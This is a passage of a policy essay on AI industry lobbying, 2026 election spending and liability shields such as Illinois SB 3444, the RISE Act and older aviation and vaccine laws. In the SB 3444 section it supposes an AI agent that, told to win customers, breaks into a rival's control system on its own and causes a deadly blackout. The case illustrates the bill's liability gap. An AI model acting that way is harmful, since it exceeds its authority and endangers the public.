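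Whether drivers gained from the measure depends on what it is compared with. The companies had never treated them as employees, so compared with existing practice, drivers gained the wage floor, accident insurance and, if they averaged at least 15 engaged hours a week, money for health insurance. Compared with Assembly Bill 5, which was already in force, they lost their claim to overtime, paid sick leave, unemployment insurance and ordinary workers' compensation. They kept the freedom to choose their hours, which many valued, although employment law allows employers to offer it too.

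### When breaking a rule opens it to debate

Michael Kang defends some of this conduct. Taxi rules had protected existing firms for decades, and few passengers knew what the rules were. A company that openly defies such a rule forces officials to decide publicly whether it still makes sense. In Kang's view this can be healthy even if the company loses, as it did at first in Austin. Barry and Pollman add that these companies can offset the advantage Olson saw in small, organised groups, such as taxi owners. An app that lets passengers object in a minute makes it easier for them to take part.

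The argument works well for taxi medallions but less well for Proposition 22. Legislators had passed Assembly Bill 5 just the year before, with app drivers very much in mind, so it was not an outdated rule. Most of the voters were potential passengers, who could expect higher fares and longer waits if drivers got sick leave. Legislators can learn from a referendum what the majority wants, but a referendum does little to protect a minority harmed by the result. Barry and Pollman also expect these companies to use their political power in their own interest, whether or not the public benefits.

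According to Kang, the strategy works against elected governments, which worry about popularity, but does little against competitors or injured customers who can sue for themselves. This also bears on the argument over private lawsuits in the chatbot bills. An attorney general who wants to be re-elected may hesitate to act against an app that millions of people enjoy, while a family whose child has been hurt has no such reason to hesitate. A company that relies on its popularity therefore has a strong interest in keeping enforcement with public officials.

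### Which steps suit AI developers

AI developers gained users quickly, with less open lawbreaking than ride-hailing companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years before California passed its chatbot law, and didn't need a license comparable to a taxi medallion. Disputes over copyright and privacy left the legality of parts of the business unclear but did not keep the product off the market.

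It is harder for AI developers to get their users to protest than it was for Uber. Uber could tell passengers that they would lose their rides, but AI users might not notice any change if a law made a developer commission an audit or pay for injuries. People who use AI can also dislike the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

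Ballot measures can still be useful to a wealthy AI developer even if they never reach a vote. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California measure on children and AI, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits. California lets sponsors withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it in return for a statute. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, did this with a privacy measure in 2018, and legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. Campaigners can therefore use the tactic against an industry. But the amount the companies spent on Proposition 22 gives a charity good reason to settle with a wealthy opponent before the campaign starts.

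AI developers can cite competition with China, an argument Uber never had. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of state laws could weaken American developers against Chinese ones, and it has also pushed for uniform rules state by state. State legislators can't easily check such a claim. The claim has some force against a rule that would stop a developer from training a model, but much less against a rule about who pays after a chatbot injures a child in Nebraska, unless the payments would be large enough to slow research.

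The threat to leave also works differently for AI developers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A developer could escape such a law only by giving up its Californian customers, which would cost far more than leaving Austin. Moving an office would cost less, and a governor may still worry about losing the jobs and taxes.

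### Election money in 2026

Developers and their investors also spent money to influence who gets elected. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026) used federal filings up to 3 November to count $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That total includes money from groups that want opposite laws. About $50.2 million of it helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

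Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is the largest network supporting lighter regulation. It wants a single national framework, which the news outlet NOTUS calls a euphemism for blocking the enforcement of state AI laws. *Leading the Future*, a page on White's Citation Needed tracking site, records that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, so four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money. The lead committee's filing, Leading the Future (2026), shows receipts of exactly $25 million for January to March, which matches the total of two gifts that Andreessen and Horowitz made on the same day in February.

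Public First, the main opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that need not name its donors, and it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026), but barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Such a condition has limited effect, since a restricted gift can pay for other work and free unrestricted money for campaigns. The nonprofit gave one of the network's super PACs nearly $10 million in a single reporting period (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and voters cannot tell which donors supplied it.

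Meta concentrated on the states. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project to elect state candidates and oppose bills it considered onerous, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Meta put $45 million into that committee and $20 million into one for California, and it also lists two smaller state committees, Forge the Future Project and Making our Tomorrow. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Meta took back $25 million in July and August in refunds it called "adjustments". Its California group had spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

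The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count, and he finished second. The result alone can't establish whether the attacks made him lose. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the attacks did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. But other state legislators may have learned from them that sponsoring an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

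Several of the networks' choices did badly in the general election. The table combines the race-by-race results in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) with the figures above. The Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC, backed by tech workers, that supports strong AI rules. Trackers differ in their estimates of the spending on Darline Graham.

| Candidate | Money from AI groups | Result |
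|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York 12th district | Leading the Future: $8.2m against. Public First: $13m–$15m for | Lost primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1m–$5.2m for | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against | Lost general election |
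| Gabe Evans, Republican, Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against | Lost |
| Rhett Marques, Republican, Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for, in the primary | Lost general election |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican, Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for, in the primary | Won |

These races are a small and unrepresentative sample, because the networks put much of their general-election money into safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Wins in safe seats make a network look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races.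 Donating to a certain winner can't change the result, but it may earn the winner's gratitude.

The losses also cannot prove that AI money repelled voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost with or without it. But Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and many other Democrats saw an advantage in the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid advertising on tech accountability, compared with only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight wants candidates to conclude that the subject wins votes, but the advertising is at least evidence that campaigns thought it would. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

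### How much pressure buys

The donors wanted favourable law, and election results are a poor measure of whether they got it. A legislator who keeps her seat may still drop a bill because she fears that donors will oppose her in the next campaign, and no filing will record why. More direct evidence comes from studies that compare lobbying with what governments then did.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington. They selected the issues largely at random from those that lobbyists were working on, interviewed people on each side, and checked what had happened up to four years later. On roughly six issues in ten, policy had not changed. The link between a side's resources and its success was weak, partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side. A more important reason is that existing policy already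 reflects earlier contests, so wealthy interests may have won their advantages long before the study began.

The economist Karam Kang reached a conclusion that sounds quite different in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). Kang collected data on the energy legislation before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and the industry's lobbying on it, and built a model in which companies decide how much to spend for and against each policy. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet the average return on lobbying spending was over 130 per cent.

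Both findings can be true because the stakes are so large. If a change in the law is worth $1 billion to a company, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain is $1 million. If the lobbying cost $435,000, the return is about 130 per cent, even though the lobbying almost certainly didn't change the outcome. An effect this small would hardly show up in a study that counts wins and losses. Kang's percentage shouldn't be applied to AI, because it depends on the model's estimate of what each policy was worth to the companies and comes from one industry in one Congress.

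AI developers spend little on federal lobbying compared with these stakes. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million across all its business, not only AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Leading the Future spent more on opposing Bores than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year.

Baumgartner's results also suggest that money should go further in blocking a law than in passing one, because blocking is usually easier. That favours developers in a state with no AI statute, where they only need a bill to fail. It works against them in Congress, where overriding state laws requires a majority to act, and where two attempts failed in 2025 in the face of opposition from both parties. Developers can avoid this difficulty by changing a few words in a bill that is going to pass anyway. Few voters would hear about such a change, but it could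 be worth more to a developer than a seat in Congress if it decides whether the developer must pay for carelessness or only for recklessness.

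## Limits on what developers must pay for harm

A recklessness standard and a safe harbour are two of the four common ways to reduce what a company owes for harm. The others are a damages cap, which sets a maximum payment for successful claims, and a time limit, which ends the right to sue after a fixed period.

Each limit would have affected Richard Grimshaw's case against Ford differently. A cap of $1 million would have left him about $1.5 million short of the compensation the jury awarded. Under a recklessness standard, he would have received no compensation without proving what Ford's managers knew. Under a safe harbour for companies that publish crash-test results, Ford could have escaped liability by publishing the tests the Pinto failed. A time limit would probably not have mattered, because the car was only six months old, but it can bar claims by people with mesothelioma, which usually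 appears decades after exposure to asbestos.

### How a cap changes spending on safety

Economists predict the effect of such limits with a simple formula, which appears in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be what a firm spends on preventing an accident, p(x) the chance of an accident after that spending, and L the loss if one happens. Society's total cost is lowest when the firm chooses the x that minimises

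x + p(x)L

which is the cost of prevention plus the average loss. Under unlimited strict liability the firm pays both parts, so the cheapest choice for the firm is also the cheapest for everyone. If the firm never pays more than C, it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) min(L, C)

where min(L, C) is whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose an AI developer's product could cause a $10 billion disaster, so that L is 10,000 in millions of dollars, and let p(x) = 0.01e^(−x/50). With no safety spending, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, and every $34.7 million spent halves it. The first $1 million prevents about $2 million of expected loss. Later millions prevent less, and beyond $34.7 million each one prevents less than it costs. A firm with unlimited liability therefore spends $34.7 million.

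With a cap of $6 billion, the first $1 million the firm spends reduces its expected payments by only about $1.2 million, and it stops spending at $9.1 million. With a cap of $1 billion, the first $1 million would reduce them by about $200,000, so the firm spends nothing. In this example, the same is true for any cap of $5 billion or less.

| Most the firm can pay ($m) | Safety spending ($m) | Chance of disaster | Firm's expected payment ($m) | Expected loss left with victims ($m) |
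|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (full loss) | 34.7 | 0.5% | 50 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 9.1 | 0.83% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 10 | 90 |

The last column is the chance of disaster multiplied by the part of the loss the firm does not pay. Under the $6 billion cap, that is 0.83 per cent of $4 billion, or $33.3 million.

The $6 billion cap cuts the firm's liability by 40 per cent but its safety spending by almost three-quarters. Its expected payment stays at $50 million because the payment is smaller but more likely. The firm saves $25.5 million on safety, while victims lose $33.3 million.

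Nobody knows p(x) for an AI system, and a firm that fears for its reputation may spend more than the formula predicts, so the formula is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. A time limit on lawsuits has much the same effect as a cap. If half of the $10 billion loss were discovered too late for anyone to sue, this firm would again spend nothing.

### When a company cannot pay, or need not

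A company's assets limit what it can pay for harm, even if no legislature has set a cap. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000. That person can lose only $30,000, and so treats the accident as a $30,000 risk. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A developer with $1 billion in assets would likewise behave as if its liability were capped at $1 billion.

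Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also considered whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most of the start-ups probably could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might have been able to pay by raising more money.

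Those figures date from mid-2025. By May 2026 Anthropic had reportedly agreed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. A company of that size looks much more able to pay a $20 billion judgment. But a valuation depends on the profits investors expect, so it could collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed the money.

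Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a firm that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose a court sets due care at $34.7 million. A firm that can pay at most $6 billion would choose to spend that amount, because the alternative is to spend $9.1 million on care and expect to pay another $50 million in damages. A firm that can pay at most $1 billion would not take due care, because it would expect to pay only $10 million in damages if it spent nothing. Firms begin to choose due care when the most they can pay is about $3.5 billion. Negligence can therefore lead firms to take full care when they would take less under strict liability, as Shavell showed in general terms.

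With the $6 billion limit, disasters are rarer under negligence, but victims bear a larger expected loss. They lose $50 million on average, compared with $33.3 million under strict liability, because a careful firm pays them nothing under negligence. The reduction in disasters also depends on a court working out how much care was due, which strict liability doesn't require and which is hard when few people outside the company understand the system.

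A recklessness standard lets firms avoid liability in the same way, but for much less money. Suppose a court would find a developer reckless only if it spent less than $5 million on safety. The developer could then spend $5 million and owe nothing. The chance of disaster would be about 0.9 per cent, and victims would bear an expected loss of about $90 million. That is as bad for them as the $1 billion cap, even if the developer could afford to pay for all the harm.

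### The case for limits

Full liability can also keep useful products off the market. If an AI system helps a chemist find a new antibiotic, the developer collects a subscription fee while patients get most of the benefit. Suppose the product in the example is worth $200 million to society, but its developer can collect only $60 million. Under unlimited strict liability, safety and expected damages would cost the developer $84.7 million, so it would not release the product, and society would lose a net benefit of about $115 million. A $6 billion cap would reduce the developer's cost to $59.1 million, so it would release the product. Society would gain about $108 million, although the product would be less safe.

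This is a good argument for helping the developer, but not for making victims pay for the help. A $25 million subsidy would also get the product released, with full safety spending, and taxpayers who share in the benefits would bear the cost. The argument is weaker still where the ordinary rule is negligence, because a careful developer would spend $34.7 million, owe no damages and release the product without a cap. Its remaining worry would be how much care a court will demand of a new technology, especially after a disaster. A safe harbour with clear and demanding conditions could reduce that uncertainty.

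Some losses are also too large or too uncertain to insure. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that without a cap, premiums for AI catastrophes would be prohibitive. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), companies feared claims larger than they could pay, and existing ways of sharing risk did not reassure them. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which set special rules for nuclear claims.

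Trout also suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less business without making them more careful. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it is plausible that more liability eventually adds little safety. The argument supports a very high cap, but not a rule under which a careless developer pays nothing.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have done

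Illinois Senate Bill 3444 combined a recklessness standard with a safe harbour. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is titled, would have protected any developer that had trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as one whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations or whose computing costs exceed $100 million. Safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act use thresholds to place extra duties on the largest developers, but this bill would have given them extra protection. A start-up whose model cost $5 million would still have been liable for carelessness if the model caused a disaster.

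The shield applies to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. If a careless developer's system seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue under ordinary law, but if it injured 100, the developer could claim the shield against every one of them.

A critical harm must also arise either because the model helps someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acts "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill therefore covers acts a model takes on its own, including those of a misaligned system.

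A power company might tell an AI agent to win more customers, and the agent might break into a rival's control system and cause a blackout that kills 100 people. If no employee ordered the attack or knew about it, the developer could claim the shield. If a hacker had directed the same attack step by step, the harm would fall outside the bill's definition and ordinary law would apply. The developer would have more protection when its own system went wrong than when a criminal misused it, even though in the first case there may be nobody else to blame.

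The victims of such a blackout may not be the developer's customers, and people who aren't customers can't pressure a company by taking their business elsewhere. Trout's 2025 review of economic research concludes that liability matters more for safety when the victims aren't customers. SB 3444 would have weakened liability where competition was least likely to make developers improve safety.

The developer loses the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of the blackout would probably need evidence that the developer knew its agents might attack other companies' systems and disregarded the danger. A developer that tested its agents poorly might know less about the danger than one that tested them well, and so look less reckless.

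The developer must also publish two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol, which summarises at a high level how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it, how it reduces the risk, how it protects the model from theft and how it monitors the model after release. The protocol must state "whether and how" outsiders assess the risks, so a developer could comply by stating that no outsiders do. The second is a transparency report, which identifies the model and summarises the test results and the steps taken in response.

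The bill does not set a level of safety the model must reach or require anyone to check the documents. The company may redact them to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. The company must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, a company that promised to monitor its agents but stopped a month after release would still meet this condition, although the lapse might be evidence of recklessness.

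A developer need not publish the documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol also counts as compliant if it agrees to follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, or if it signs an agreement that lets a US federal agency evaluate its models. The agency must have access, but the model does not have to do well in the evaluation. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework is also enough. The whole act, including its shield, would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

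### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI testified for the bill. In April 2026 a company spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI also wanted consistent rules, and it argues on its website that states can create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another.

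OpenAI had made a related request in August 2025. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical commentary by nomadsvagabonds, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor that developers that comply with federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbour from the state's AI rules. SB 3444's provisions on the EU code and federal agreements follow a similar idea. But a company can be spared duplicate paperwork and still face claims from injured people, so the case for consistency does not explain the liability shield.

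Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description overstates the bill's protection, which doesn't cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and was supporting another bill.

Two law professors without that commercial interest made similar criticisms. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Lior was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts may not apply to AI, but the criticism would still hold because the bill is also more lenient than negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability,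 objected that developers would receive almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting "a very weak requirement."

OpenAI changed its position in May. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony obtained by Transformer. She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path towards national standards. OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbour, she wrote, and some people had taken this as an endorsement.

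That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which does not require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. Publication is only a condition of the shield, so without the shield the bill would do almost nothing. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. OpenAI's reversal may not have been decisive, since experts had already told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that in July the governor signed SB 315, a different safety bill that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed.

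### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower shield in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called her proposal the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how their models work. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, covers errors made by AI products that licensed professionals use to serve clients. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions.

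Those conditions are more demanding than SB 3444's. The developer must publish a model card describing the system's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish the model's specification, including hidden instructions, any "constitution" that guided its training and the guidance for human raters. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures. If it discovers a serious new type of failure, it has 30 days to update the documents. If it fails to do so, it loses the shield for later harm caused by the missed update. The shield does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

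One weakness is that the model card need only be as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If the whole industry discloses little, a company can disclose little too. Ordinary negligence law is stricter, because a company that follows industry custom can still be found negligent.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis said the bill did not create "blanket immunity" and that professionals remained responsible for their advice. This differs from SB 3444, because the patient can still sue someone who owes them a duty of care. But if the doctor reads the documentation, checks the scan as carefully as any good doctor would and still misses the tumour, the doctor has not been negligent. The developer is immune even if it was careless, so the patient bears the loss. The bill's definition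 of an error expressly includes misleading output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm".

The RISE Act would also override state-law claims wherever its shield applied, although patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

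### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Trout's 2024 paper proposes making AI developers liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from the businesses using its system.

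Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, and its system caused $30 billion of harm. Under SB 3444, the developer could owe nothing. Under Trout's proposal with a cap of $20 billion, it would owe $20 billion regardless of fault, and victims would be $10 billion short unless the government made up the difference.

The cap would not necessarily reduce safety, because Trout would set it well above what the developer could otherwise pay and require insurance to cover it. In the earlier example, a firm with $1 billion of assets spent nothing on safety and left victims with an expected loss of $90 million. If the same firm had to insure against claims of up to $6 billion, with premiums that reflected its safety spending, it would spend $9.1 million on safety and the victims' expected loss would fall to $33.3 million. This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is.

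Exclusive liability is harder to defend. It spares victims from working out which of several companies was at fault, and it reduces legal costs. But a hospital that ignored a developer's warnings would owe its patients nothing under the scheme. Trout relies on research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. That may be true of an agent that runs for days without supervision, but it is less convincing for a tool that a doctor consults.

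The nuclear schemes that inspired the proposal make a reactor's operator liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that such schemes have limitations when applied to AI insurance. A reactor stays in one place under one company's control, but once a developer releases a model for download, someone else can remove its safeguards and run the altered version on other machines. A law that made the original developer solely liable would spare the person who removed the safeguards.

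## What favourable laws did in earlier industries

In Shavell's formula, only the company's spending affects the chance of an accident. Many accidents also depend on the user. For example, a pilot who skips an inspection makes a crash more likely. If a law reduces what a manufacturer owes for accidents, the manufacturer has less reason to be careful and the pilot has more, so accidents may rise or fall. Several industries have obtained such laws, and their history gives some evidence of which effect was stronger and who paid.

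### Old aircraft

General aviation is civil flying other than by airlines, mostly in small planes. AIN's trade-press article *Remembering GARA* (2024) reports that general aviation deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Small planes can fly for half a century or more, so a crash victim could sue Cessna over a plane it had sold in the 1930s.

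The campaign to change the law began in 1986. According to *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993), opponents blocked it mainly because they feared that some victims would not be properly compensated. AVweb's *GARA* says the campaign's supporters in Congress, most of them from Kansas, eventually narrowed their aim to a simple time limit on lawsuits. Pilots' associations also lobbied for the limit, although their members would lose the right to sue. President Clinton spoke of economic growth and the balance of trade when he announced that he was signing the bill (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

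The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* ends a manufacturer's liability 18 years after it delivers a plane with fewer than 20 seats. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Three groups can still sue after the period ends: people who were outside the plane, patients who were on board for emergency treatment, and victims who prove that the manufacturer knowingly hid relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.

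The effect on accidents is easier to understand with a second version of the formula. Suppose the manufacturer pays a share s of the loss L and the owner pays the rest. The chance of an accident, p, depends on the manufacturer's spending x and the owner's spending y. The manufacturer minimises

x + s p(x, y)L

and the owner minimises

y + (1 − s) p(x, y)L

Inspecting a plane might cost its owner $500 and prevent $1,000 of expected loss. If the manufacturer would pay 60 per cent of any loss, the inspection saves the owner only $400, so the owner skips it. If the manufacturer would pay nothing, the inspection saves the owner the full $1,000, so the owner has it done.

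Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 1994 law to isolate the owner's side of this model. A plane that turned 18 in 1995 was built in 1977, so the law could not change how carefully the manufacturer had built it. In the 2008 working paper behind the article, they followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit before and after the law. The chance of an accident in a given year was about 0.74 per cent, and ending the manufacturer's liability cut it by 0.084 percentage points, or 11 per cent. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the published figure as 13.6 per cent.

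Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying in the exempt planes, already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. To find out whether pilots had become more careful, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators attributed to weather alone, because these should affect careful and careless pilots about equally. After the law, pilots of exempt planes in such crashes were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had a recent inspection.

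It is less clear how many lives the law saved. The working paper suggests 58 lives a year if fatal crashes fell in proportion to the rest, but its breakdown shows a decline only in minor accidents. Tabarrok's post reports that major accidents without mechanical failure declined too. The study also can't show how the law affected the design of new planes, because it covered planes already in service. That effect may be small, since a design flaw usually causes some crashes and lawsuits before a plane is 18 years old.

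Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales to this increase, and estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent. They attribute a lot to liability, which was only one of several possible causes of the industry's decline.

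Lawsuits against manufacturers fell sharply after 1994, and Cessna and Piper went back to building small planes. Pilots gave up a legal right but got a supply of new aircraft. Their passengers lost the same right, and the law gave them no other source of compensation. A passenger can still sue a careless pilot but may recover nothing if a 20-year-old design flaw caused the crash. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, describes how the law frustrated victims and their lawyers.

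### A compensation fund for vaccines

The vaccine industry's law did provide another source of compensation. In the early 1980s, parents who blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for seizures and brain damage sued its makers. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the number of such suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The manufacturers wanted protection from these suits, and parents' groups wanted quicker payment and safer vaccines.

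Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, an injured person must claim from a federal fund before suing, but need not prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the claims court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances the fund, so vaccine buyers share the cost.

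Claimants who reject the fund's decision can sue, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot argue that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs. An important design did improve under the shield when American doctors switched in the 1990s to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, but Japan had been using one since 1981, so the improvement can't be credited to the shield.

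No study of the vaccine law isolates its effect as Helland and Tabarrok did for aircraft. The manufacturers that remained kept producing, and by 2025 the fund had paid out more than $5 billion. However, disputed claims can take years, and Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit, which was worth nearly three times as much in 1986. Even so, a child with a listed injury can receive lifelong care without having to prove what a company knew.

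The shield also left other safeguards in place. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each vaccine, and the 1986 law requires doctors to report certain injuries after vaccination. In 1999 such reports helped show that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction, and its maker withdrew it about a year after approval.

### Section 230 and the early internet

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post that had allegedly defamed an investment firm. Prodigy had advertised its editorial control over its bulletin boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. A service that removed no posts would have had a lower risk of liability. The industry asked Congress for help, and in 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher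 of material that other people supply.

The courts read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an online service is not liable for a defamatory post even after someone has complained about it, although a bookshop that knowingly keeps selling a defamatory book can be. The judges feared that liability would lead services to delete any post that attracted a complaint, whether or not it was defamatory.

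Chander (2014) argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* that this law, along with lenient copyright and privacy rules, helps to explain why American companies came to dominate the internet. Chander imagines investors in 2005 considering a young company whose millions of users share text, photos and videos. The investors could lose everything if the company had to check every post or pay damages. Chander also compares American law with stricter rules in Europe, South Korea and Japan. Google and Yahoo feared Japanese copyright law so much that they kept their search servers outside Japan. Google helped to fund Chander's research.

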